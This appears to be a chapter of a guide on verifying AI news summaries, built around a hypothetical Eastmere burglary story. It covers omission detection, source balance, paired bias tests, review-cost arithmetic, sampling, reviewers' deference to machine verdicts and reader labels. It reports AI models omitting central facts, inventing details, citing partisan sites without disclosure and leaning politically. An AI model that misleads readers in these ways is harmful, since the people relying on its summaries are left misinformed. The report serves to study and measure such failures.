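Software can also build the pool from other news reports. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OmiGraph, a system that collects articles published shortly before a story, for example in the previous three days, and keeps those closest to it in meaning. A language model then compares sentences from the story with sentences from the other articles and judges whether the story left something out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". The system combines these judgments to classify the story as misinformation or not.

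Adding OmiGraph to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 scores by an average of 5.4% and their accuracy by 5.3% on an English and a Chinese dataset. These gains show that omissions help to identify false stories, but not how many of the omissions the system reports are real or whether the motives it infers are correct. The motive hardly matters for an AI summary, because the reader is equally misinformed if the model dropped a fact by accident.

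A three-day pool would probably miss Eastmere's older burglary figures unless a reporter had just written about them. It would also miss any fact that all the outlets left out. If several outlets had copied one agency report, that agency's choice of facts would count several times.

### What the reader ends up believing

Another approach compares what a reader would conclude from a text with what the evidence justifies. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines this gap as misleadingness. In one example, a social media post gives accurate figures for a US poverty measure under Presidents Trump and Biden. Readers would conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, but the post gives too little information about the pandemic and temporary relief programs, which also affected the figures.

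Yi lists six ways to mislead: fabrication, wrong context, omission, misattribution, exaggeration and unsupported inference. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, analyzed misleading messages using only the claim and brief context. They often identified what a reader would conclude, but were much worse at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by omission. This is partly a limit of the test, because a model can't easily identify a missing fact if the material it receives also leaves it out.

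Yi also describes a dataset by Li and colleagues that compares what readers would gather from a news preview with what the full article supports. A checker could treat an AI summary as the preview. A reader of the Eastmere summary would probably conclude that burglary is surging because the station closed and that the council won't act. The pages and tables support only the conclusion that burglary rose from a low level for unknown reasons and that the council will decide in March.

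Summaries of research can mislead by leaving out a study's limits and so overgeneralizing its findings. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 hospital patients over six weeks, and the summary states that the drug lowers blood pressure. A lenient verifier might pass this because the page contains nearly the same words. A checker can look for this problem by recording who was studied, how many people took part and for how long, and then checking which of these details the summary omitted.

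### The missing collision

Some facts clearly belong on the list. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) had AI models summarize clips of a traffic accident, and most of the summaries left out the accident.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize two 25-second animated clips. Both clips show a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The main difference is that one has a stop sign and the other has a yield sign. The researchers asked for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, and each model summarized each clip five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added details that were not in the clips, such as extra vehicles.

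These figures are a poor guide to AI news summaries because they come from summarizing video, not text. One summary stated that the pedestrian didn't enter the road, which suggests that the model misidentified what happened rather than omitting the collision as unimportant. An article about a collision would state that fact in plain words. The test was also small, with two short clips and one prompt, and one of the two models was small and older.

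The second part of the study tested people's memory. Participants watched one of the clips and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it. Some summaries matched the clip. In others, the researchers had swapped the sign, so people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, or the reverse. Participants then took a 12-question test with two choices per question. Among the 328 people whose answers counted, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one. Participants still remembered other details well, and 96.6% knew whether the scene took place by day or at night.

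The researchers also told participants that either an AI or a person had written the summary. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), neither this information nor participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it made a difference. An "AI-generated" label therefore may not protect readers from a wrong detail.

The 39-point gap probably overstates the harm from the misleading summary. An accurate summary would have reminded people who had forgotten the sign, so the gap includes that help as well as the harm. The 44.8% score is also close to what guessing would produce on a two-choice question. If about half of the participants read the misleading version, chance could account for the difference from 50%. Some people may have adopted the wrong sign while others became unsure.

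The experiment did not test whether omitting the collision would make people forget it. The closest parallel in news is someone who reads an article and, days later, a faulty summary of it. That person may misremember what the article reported, though the study's participants did not read articles.

### Who gets to speak

A summary can include the right facts but give only one side's explanation of them. To test for this, a program lists every person or organization the summary quotes or cites, records what kind of source each is, and compares the totals for each kind with those for the original articles. The Eastmere summary includes residents and the council but no police officer, and it merges two residents with different views into one group.

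AI models often make mistakes when listing an article's attributions to sources. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) describes a test of 13 models on 43 news articles in which trained students had marked 645 attributions. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.7%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (80.0%) listed them with at least 80% accuracy. The articles averaged 15 attributions, so even these two models would get roughly two or three wrong in each, enough to change the balance in a close case. The models tested were current in December 2025, and newer ones may do better.

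Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* reports that the models recorded a source's name, title and type with 80% to 93% accuracy, but none scored above 56% at identifying why a source was in the story. A shopkeeper may appear as a witness to a burglary or as a campaigner for the police station, and anyone who counts these roles as the same will misjudge the story's balance.

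Counting sources also requires knowing who is behind them. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of sites that look like local newspapers but have political ties. Of seven chatbots' 168 answers about elections, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. These citations don't prove that the answers were slanted, since a partisan site can report a candidate's speech accurately, but readers needed to know about the ties to judge for themselves. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

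### Swapping the parties

Paired prompts test whether a model treats similar cases alike. A tester might ask for a summary of the case for reopening Eastmere's station, then use the same wording to ask for the case against it. The two answers should be similar in length and care, and the model should not add warnings to only one of them. If the model refuses 2 of 100 requests for one side and 11 of the 100 matching requests for the other, the tester has found unequal treatment without having to decide which side is right.

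Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* explains that Anthropic used this method to compare its own models with competitors'. Each pair had one prompt that favored a left-leaning perspective and one that favored a right-leaning one, and Anthropic graded the answers on even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

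A company that grades its own products has a conflict of interest, although this one ranked two rivals slightly higher. A bigger limitation is that the prompts concerned US politics and each conversation had only one question, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model summarizes news pages. A model could also write two equally polite and thorough answers while taking its facts for both from sources on one side.

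Swapping gets harder with more than two parties, since ten parties make 45 possible pairs. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favor certain parties when researchers in Denmark asked them which party to vote for. This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot how to vote, but it is weaker evidence about summaries, which shouldn't recommend a party at all.

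Testers can also change the language of a question. In February 2026, six chatbots answered multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services. They got 79% right in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages or regions, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, and they favored English-language sources. Even the best systems lost 11% to 13% when they had to write their own answers. Each region had its own questions, as Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* explains, so harder stories could account for part of the gap between languages. Asking the same questions in each language would separate the effect of language from that of story difficulty.

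### What the Forum AI study's 90% combines

The most quoted figure on bias in AI news answers comes from Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models. In May 2026, it reported that answers about elections from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

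An answer counts toward the 90% if it fails any of those three tests. Nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, and another 54% or so failed only on bias or sources. About five in six of the answers with no factual error still failed. A headline saying that chatbots are wrong about elections 90% of the time would therefore be false.

The figure also covers only part of the study. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a total of 3,136 prompts and 12,542 answers, on subjects including health care, education and consumer questions. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that about 30% of all answers had a factual error, nearly a quarter were not politically neutral and about 15% cited foreign state-controlled media.

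Even if no answer had more than one of these faults, they would affect at most about 70% of answers. For the combined failure rate to reach 90%, the election answers must have been much less neutral than the rest, or "source selection" must include faults other than citing state media. The second possibility matters because a source-quality test needs a pass mark. In *NewsBench*, Claude had the highest average source-quality score, 81.5 out of 100. An answer with that score would pass if the mark were 70 but fail if it were 85, so the choice of mark could greatly change the combined failure rate for the same answers.

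The results for each chatbot and type of question are more useful than the overall figure. ChatGPT's answers were free of false claims 91.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Errors appeared in 44% of answers about breaking news and in 26% of those on longer-lasting subjects. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) also reports that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media. Some of those citations may have been appropriate, since a Chinese state newspaper is a reasonable source for the Chinese government's position.

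Among the answers that failed Forum AI's neutrality test, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. A *Washington Post* analysis in June also found that ChatGPT often presented left-leaning arguments, but that Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The two results for Gemini are compatible because a model can give balanced answers most of the time and still lean left in the rest.

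Forum AI did the grading with its own AI model, which it built to imitate experts in fields such as journalism, law, economics and foreign policy (*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). The experts often disagreed about whether recent news claims were true, so the error rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Forum AI also benefits if people believe that AI companies need outside evaluators. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data, which is reasonable because a reader would need the individual verdicts to see what produced the 90%.

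### What would count as neutral?

Every test of bias compares a text with some idea of a fair one. People disagree about what makes a text fair. The main standards are equal space for each side, space in proportion to the evidence, and wording that people on opposing sides accept.

Equal space is the easiest standard to check. A program can count the words or facts for each side without anyone deciding who is right, so the checker's own politics have less influence. Equal space suits questions of value, such as whether a police station is worth a tenth of a town's budget, but it works badly when one side has most of the evidence. In *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 study that Wessel and colleagues cite, Boykoff and Boykoff argued that leading US newspapers had distorted the science of global warming by balancing it against its critics. Someone also has to decide which sides exist. Eastmere, for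 example, might have a third group that wants more patrols and no station.

Weighting by evidence serves a reader who wants to know what is true. It would give only a clause to the idea that the closure caused the burglaries, because the only support is one resident's opinion. But someone has to weigh the evidence, and people who distrust the summary may distrust that person too. Evidence also can't settle how much a town should pay to feel safer.

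A government could impose its own definition of bias. President Trump issued an order requiring chatbots from companies that do business with the government to be free of political bias, but its definition of bias leans toward the government's own positions, according to Briefly. The best argument for using raters from opposing camps is the fear that one party will write the standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* concedes that Forum AI's project fails if people see its experts as representing one political camp.

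Such a panel should not simply average its ratings, because an average can hide one group's disapproval. Suppose ten supporters of reopening the station and ten opponents rate two sentences. Nine supporters and eight opponents call the first sentence fair, while ten supporters and only two opponents call the second fair. The second sentence still has an average approval of 60%. Taking the lower of the two groups' approval rates instead gives 80% for the first sentence and 20% for the second.

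However, agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee truth, because both groups may share a mistake. One group may also reject an accurate fact because it hurts their case. For example, supporters of reopening might well vote against mentioning the 30 burglaries. The groups also need to suit the topic, and two that represent US politics would be little use for judging a summary of Danish news.

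These standards work better on different parts of a summary than as rivals for all of it. Evidence should decide which factual claims go in and how firmly to state them, even if one camp objects. Where the dispute is about values, each position with substantial support should get a fair hearing. A mixed panel is most useful for testing the wording and for finding relevant facts that one side would overlook. An Eastmere summary written this way might read:

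> Burglaries in Eastmere rose from 10 to 14 last year but remain well below the 30 recorded five years ago. One resident blames the closure of the police station, and another blames broken street lights. The council, which would have to spend a tenth of its budget to reopen the station, has postponed its decision until March.

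## Deciding what people must review

An editor can write a fair Eastmere summary in a few minutes, but editors can't give that much attention to every claim when a service publishes thousands of summaries a day. The publisher has to decide which claims software can approve alone and which a person must review. The decision depends on how common errors are, how many the verifier misses and how much harm a missed error does.

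### The review calculation

Suppose a batch of summaries contains 1,000 claims and the cited pages fail to support 110 of them, the share Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews. A verifier that catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 99 unsupported claims and about 44 supported ones, or about 143 in all. Editors who read only those 143 would review about a seventh of the claims and could find nine-tenths of the unsupported ones. The other 11 would be among the about 857 claims the verifier passed.

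To find those 11, editors would have to read all 857, or about 78 claims for each error. At five minutes a claim, that is 6.5 hours per error. Full review is worth it when

**harm from one missed error > cost of reviewing one claim × passed claims / missed errors**

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are unsupported. The table uses the same verifier throughout.

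| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Flagged | Caught | Missed | Reading time per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 18 | 2 | 39 hours |
| 110 | 143 | 99 | 11 | 6.5 hours |
| 433 | 418 | 390 | 43 | 1.1 hours |

The last row uses the corrected estimate by Agnoli and colleagues for health overviews. A wrong kickoff time for a football match rarely does enough harm to justify 6.5 hours of review, so a sports site with the middle row's error rate can reasonably check only the flagged claims. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm, so full review makes sense even at the lowest error rate. At the last row's error rate, though, a publisher should probably fix or withdraw the product before hiring people to rewrite nearly half of it.

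A less accurate verifier saves editors less work. With the error rates of HallOumi, the verifier in the health study, editors would have to read about 313 flagged claims in the 110-error batch. That is more than twice as many as with the more accurate verifier, and they would catch one more error.

The calculation also leaves out facts that the software never extracted as claims. At the rate Xu and colleagues measured, a batch of 1,000 claims would come with about 200 unchecked facts. If 11% of those lacked support, about 22 would be errors, twice as many as the verifier missed. Editors should therefore read the summary itself as well as the flagged claims.

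All of this concerns only whether the cited pages support the claims. The 890 supported claims may still include false ones, like the misprinted opening year of the bridge. If the cited pages were wrong about 3% of them, there would be about 27 more errors, and even a verifier that judged support perfectly would pass them all.

### Claims that always go to a person

Some claims can do so much harm that a person should check them whatever the verdict.

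| Type of claim | Why a pass isn't enough | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation against a named person | A mistake can damage someone's reputation and bring a lawsuit | Confirm the identity, the exact allegation, who made it and how the person responded |
| Health or legal advice | Readers may act on it, and the right advice varies with the patient or the place | Compare it with current official guidance, or ask a specialist |
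| Breaking news | The cited page may already be out of date | Look for newer reports and give the time of the information |
| Claim from a single source | Several links may all lead back to one report | Find the original and name it in the text |
| Figure that carries the story | A correct figure can still mislead | Check the total, the period and the comparison |

These rules rest mostly on reasoning about harm, since no experiment seems to have compared different sets of them. The evidence is strongest for health. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones, though the difference was smaller for short questions. This means there are often no citations to check where mistakes matter most. Of the 413 overviews for questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% recommended care with appropriate urgency,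 but about 21 did not.

The public has similar priorities. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots. Knowing that a chatbot was unsure of its answer was important to 79% for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, but only 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. A publisher that covers personal finance could reasonably add investment advice to the table.

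The rule about figures would send Eastmere's 40% rise in burglaries to an editor, who could then look up the older police tables.

Every rule adds work for editors. If the rules sent them another 100 passed claims, they would have 243 claims to review instead of 143. After a few months, the publisher should know which rules are helping editors find errors and can narrow the others.

### Sampling the claims that pass

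To estimate how many errors the verifier misses, people need to check a random sample of the claims it passed, not only the claims it flagged. The sample must be random because editors choosing for themselves tend to pick claims that look odd, and the errors a verifier misses often look normal.

If a share *p* of the passed claims is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* claims contains no errors is (1 - *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, the sample size must be at least

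***n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - *p*)**

This is close to 3 divided by *p*.

| Error rate among passed claims | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

In the example, 11 of the 857 passed claims (1.3%) are unsupported, so the sample should be about 232. The formula assumes a very large pool, so about 204 would be enough for a single batch of this size. Xu and colleagues checked 20 of the verdicts their verifier had labeled "clear". If 5% of the "clear" verdicts were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors more than a third of the time.

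If editors check 299 claims and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more work than detecting a problem. Estimating a rate of about 1.3% to within one percentage point would take nearly 500 claims. A small newsroom could check 60 claims a week, which would probably reveal a jump to 5% within that week. It could then combine several weeks of results to estimate lower rates.

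Editors should log every correction and every false alarm. A useful entry has the claim, a saved copy of the cited page, the verifier's verdict and version, the editor's verdict, the kind of error and the date of the fix. It needs separate fields for whether the page supports the claim and whether the claim is true, because a verifier that passes a false claim matching its source has not made an error. For Eastmere, one entry would record that the summary said the council had refused to reopen the station, while the saved page reported a postponement to March.

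Once the log has enough entries from the random sample and the flagged claims, the publisher can calculate the verifier's error rates on its own material instead of relying on the vendor's figures. It should start a new count whenever the verifier or the summarization model changes. Reader complaints also belong in the log, but they are a poor measure of the error rate because readers report only the mistakes they notice.

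### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

The calculations so far assume that people will recognize an unsupported claim when they read it, but people often accept a machine's verdict when it is wrong. The best recent evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. They recruited 208 English speakers online and gave each person eight claims from fact-checking websites. For every claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

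The team randomly assigned participants to three groups. One read an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and percentage restated in words.

Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations made no clear difference to these rates. Participants used wrong verdicts 36% of the time in the control group, 39% when the verdict was explained and 32% when the uncertainty was explained, but these differences could be due to chance.

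The explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence. In the control group, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People also rated explanations of wrong verdicts nearly as useful as explanations of right ones (4.8 and 5.5 out of 7). But some participants said a flawed explanation had helped them spot the AI's mistake.

The 36% rate may not apply to professional editors. The participants were not experts, they had five minutes per claim, and the AI was wrong about half of the claims, far more often than a decent verifier would be. Nobody judged the claims without AI advice, so the study can't show how many mistakes people would have made on their own. As a rough guide, if editors reading the 857 passed claims accepted 36% of the wrong passes, they would find only 7 of the 11 missed errors, and the reviewing time per error found would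 rise from 6.5 hours to about 10.

An older experiment had a similar result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to check claims with the help of either a language model or a search engine. Those who used the model relied too heavily on its explanations when these were wrong. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but their wrong explanations are probably no less convincing.

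One way to reduce deference is cognitive forcing, in which reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. The evidence should also be next to the claim. In the 2026 experiment, it was one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside pages. But participants in the 2026 experiment were paid to check claims, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Participants also complained that the researchers had hidden the names of the sources, which a newsroom tool should show.

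### How fact-checkers and newsrooms use AI

Public evidence about professional fact-checkers' use of AI tools in 2025 and 2026 is thin and comes mainly from interviews. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), researchers asked fact-checkers to describe a recent check step by step and name any AI tools they had used. According to Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, research with practitioners suggests that they need to understand how a system reached its verdict to use the system effectively. A verdict of "supported" therefore won't help them much on its own, but including the relevant passage at least gives them something to check.

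Norwegian newsrooms became more cautious about AI during the 2025 parliamentary election. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) draws on interviews with managers and journalists at organizations including the public broadcaster NRK, the commercial broadcaster TV2 and the newspaper *Dagbladet*. The managers had planned AI features for the public but dropped most of them and turned to internal tools. *Dagbladet*'s AI manager had worried that launching services too early could "trifle with democracy". Journalists used the internal tools to prepare election quizzes, for example to find out where the parties stood on each question. All four managers said such tools made the work more efficient, and the journalists partly agreed. However, one journalist admitted that her use of AI had put errors in a quiz.

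Interviews can't show whether AI makes fact-checkers more accurate. A better test would randomly assign professionals to check the same claims with or without an AI tool, then compare their errors and time. AI can catch some human mistakes, as it did in *NewsBench*, which is a reason to use it as a second reader.

### Readers as the last check

A publisher can't count on readers to catch the remaining errors by following the links, because very few follow them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at Pew Research Center analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The 1% may be a little low, because the team counted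 only the first three cited links and collected the overviews in April, after the searches.

These figures don't prove that overviews reduce clicks, since the questions that trigger an overview may also be the ones that a short answer can settle. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a randomized field experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers for two weeks. For one group, Google worked as usual. For another, the extension removed each overview and moved the other results up, so that no gap showed. (A third group used Google's AI Mode, but many of them dropped out.)

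On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 times when they could see it, a drop of 38%. Searches with no clicks were 33% more common with overviews. Searches that didn't trigger an overview showed no significant difference between the groups, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the drop. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and reported that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. That share fits the Pew data, in which cited sources received roughly one click in nine on pages with an overview.

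Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean that people were misinformed, and the experiment didn't test what they believed afterward. Many presumably had a correct answer and no reason to read on. But people who don't open another page can't notice if it contradicts the summary.

In surveys, people report checking AI output more often than the click data suggests. In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked US adults whether they check generative AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75% of the 890 who gave a usable answer said they did at least sometimes. The survey and the click data can both be right, because "sometimes" may mean rarely and many people check by running a new search instead of opening the links. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or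 contradicts what they know, which won't catch a plausible error.

People often don't check references even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The rates of hovering over or clicking references stayed below 25% for every system, and the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable.

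### Links raise trust, even when they are bad

Readers who never open a link may still trust an answer more because it has one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants randomly received answers with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or random, meaning taken from someone else's question. Answers with citations earned more trust, even when the citations were random, and five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address, so even fewer may have read a page.

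*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger randomized experiment with 4,927 US adults and text from Google's AI Overviews. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken, invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones.

The studies disagree about whether bad links earn less trust than good ones. Ding and colleagues found that they did, but their random links came from unrelated questions, so an address about car repair might appear under an answer about the Moon. An invented link can look plausible, which may explain the different results. In either case, a publisher that adds links without checking them may make its errors more persuasive.

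### Asking the assistant to look again

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told Huo that people who use a chatbot should ask it to take a "second whack" at the question by looking at the evidence and sources again and summarizing them. In his experience, the second answer is usually better.

Caulfield has tested AI search tools extensively, but the NPR and NewsGuard experiment that Huo reported did not test this advice. The closest evidence is the small trial by Usmanova and colleagues, in which a second search made Claude Opus 4.8 more accurate. That system searched again automatically, and its first search was crude, so a reader's follow-up question may help more or less than the second search did.

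A proper test would follow each answer with a randomly chosen request, either Caulfield's or a neutral one such as asking for the answer again. Graders who didn't know which request the chatbot had received would then score both answers. The test should include questions that the chatbot answered correctly the first time, because a request to reconsider could also lead it to change a right answer to a wrong one.

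Following the advice takes a reader only a few seconds, so it's worth trying. For claims that matter, opening the original source is still safer, since the same model may repeat its mistake or rely on the same bad page.

### What a label should state

The usual warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every summary, so it gives readers no help in deciding which ones to check. A label should state what someone or something has checked, for example:

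- "Sources linked, claims not checked."
- "Software compared each claim with its source. Nobody checked whether the sources are right."
- "An editor checked the figures and accusations against other evidence."

Vague labels can lead readers to assume too much. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed one person who took "high confidence" to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, or the share of it that came from the source.

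The same team showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. People who saw a "high" confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a "low" one rated it at 3.62. The average ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Both effects were small, but the indicator influenced ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. A publisher should therefore avoid showing a model's confidence unless it has tested how often "high confidence" answers are right.

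Li and Aral found that highlighting individual phrases by confidence made people trust an answer less, whether the confidence was high or low.

Kelley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of sample labels they found helpful. Participants preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" to statements that AI can make mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check. The team advises companies against repeating general warnings to regular users. Google has an interest in that conclusion, and the exercise did not test whether any label made people check more. None of these studies tested wording like "sources linked, claims not checked". Before adopting it, a publisher could randomly assign readers different labels, ask them what had been checked, and count how many open the source of a false claim.

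The original Eastmere summary should carry the first label in the list. For the revised version, an editor could write, "We compared the burglary figures with police tables," and link to the tables.
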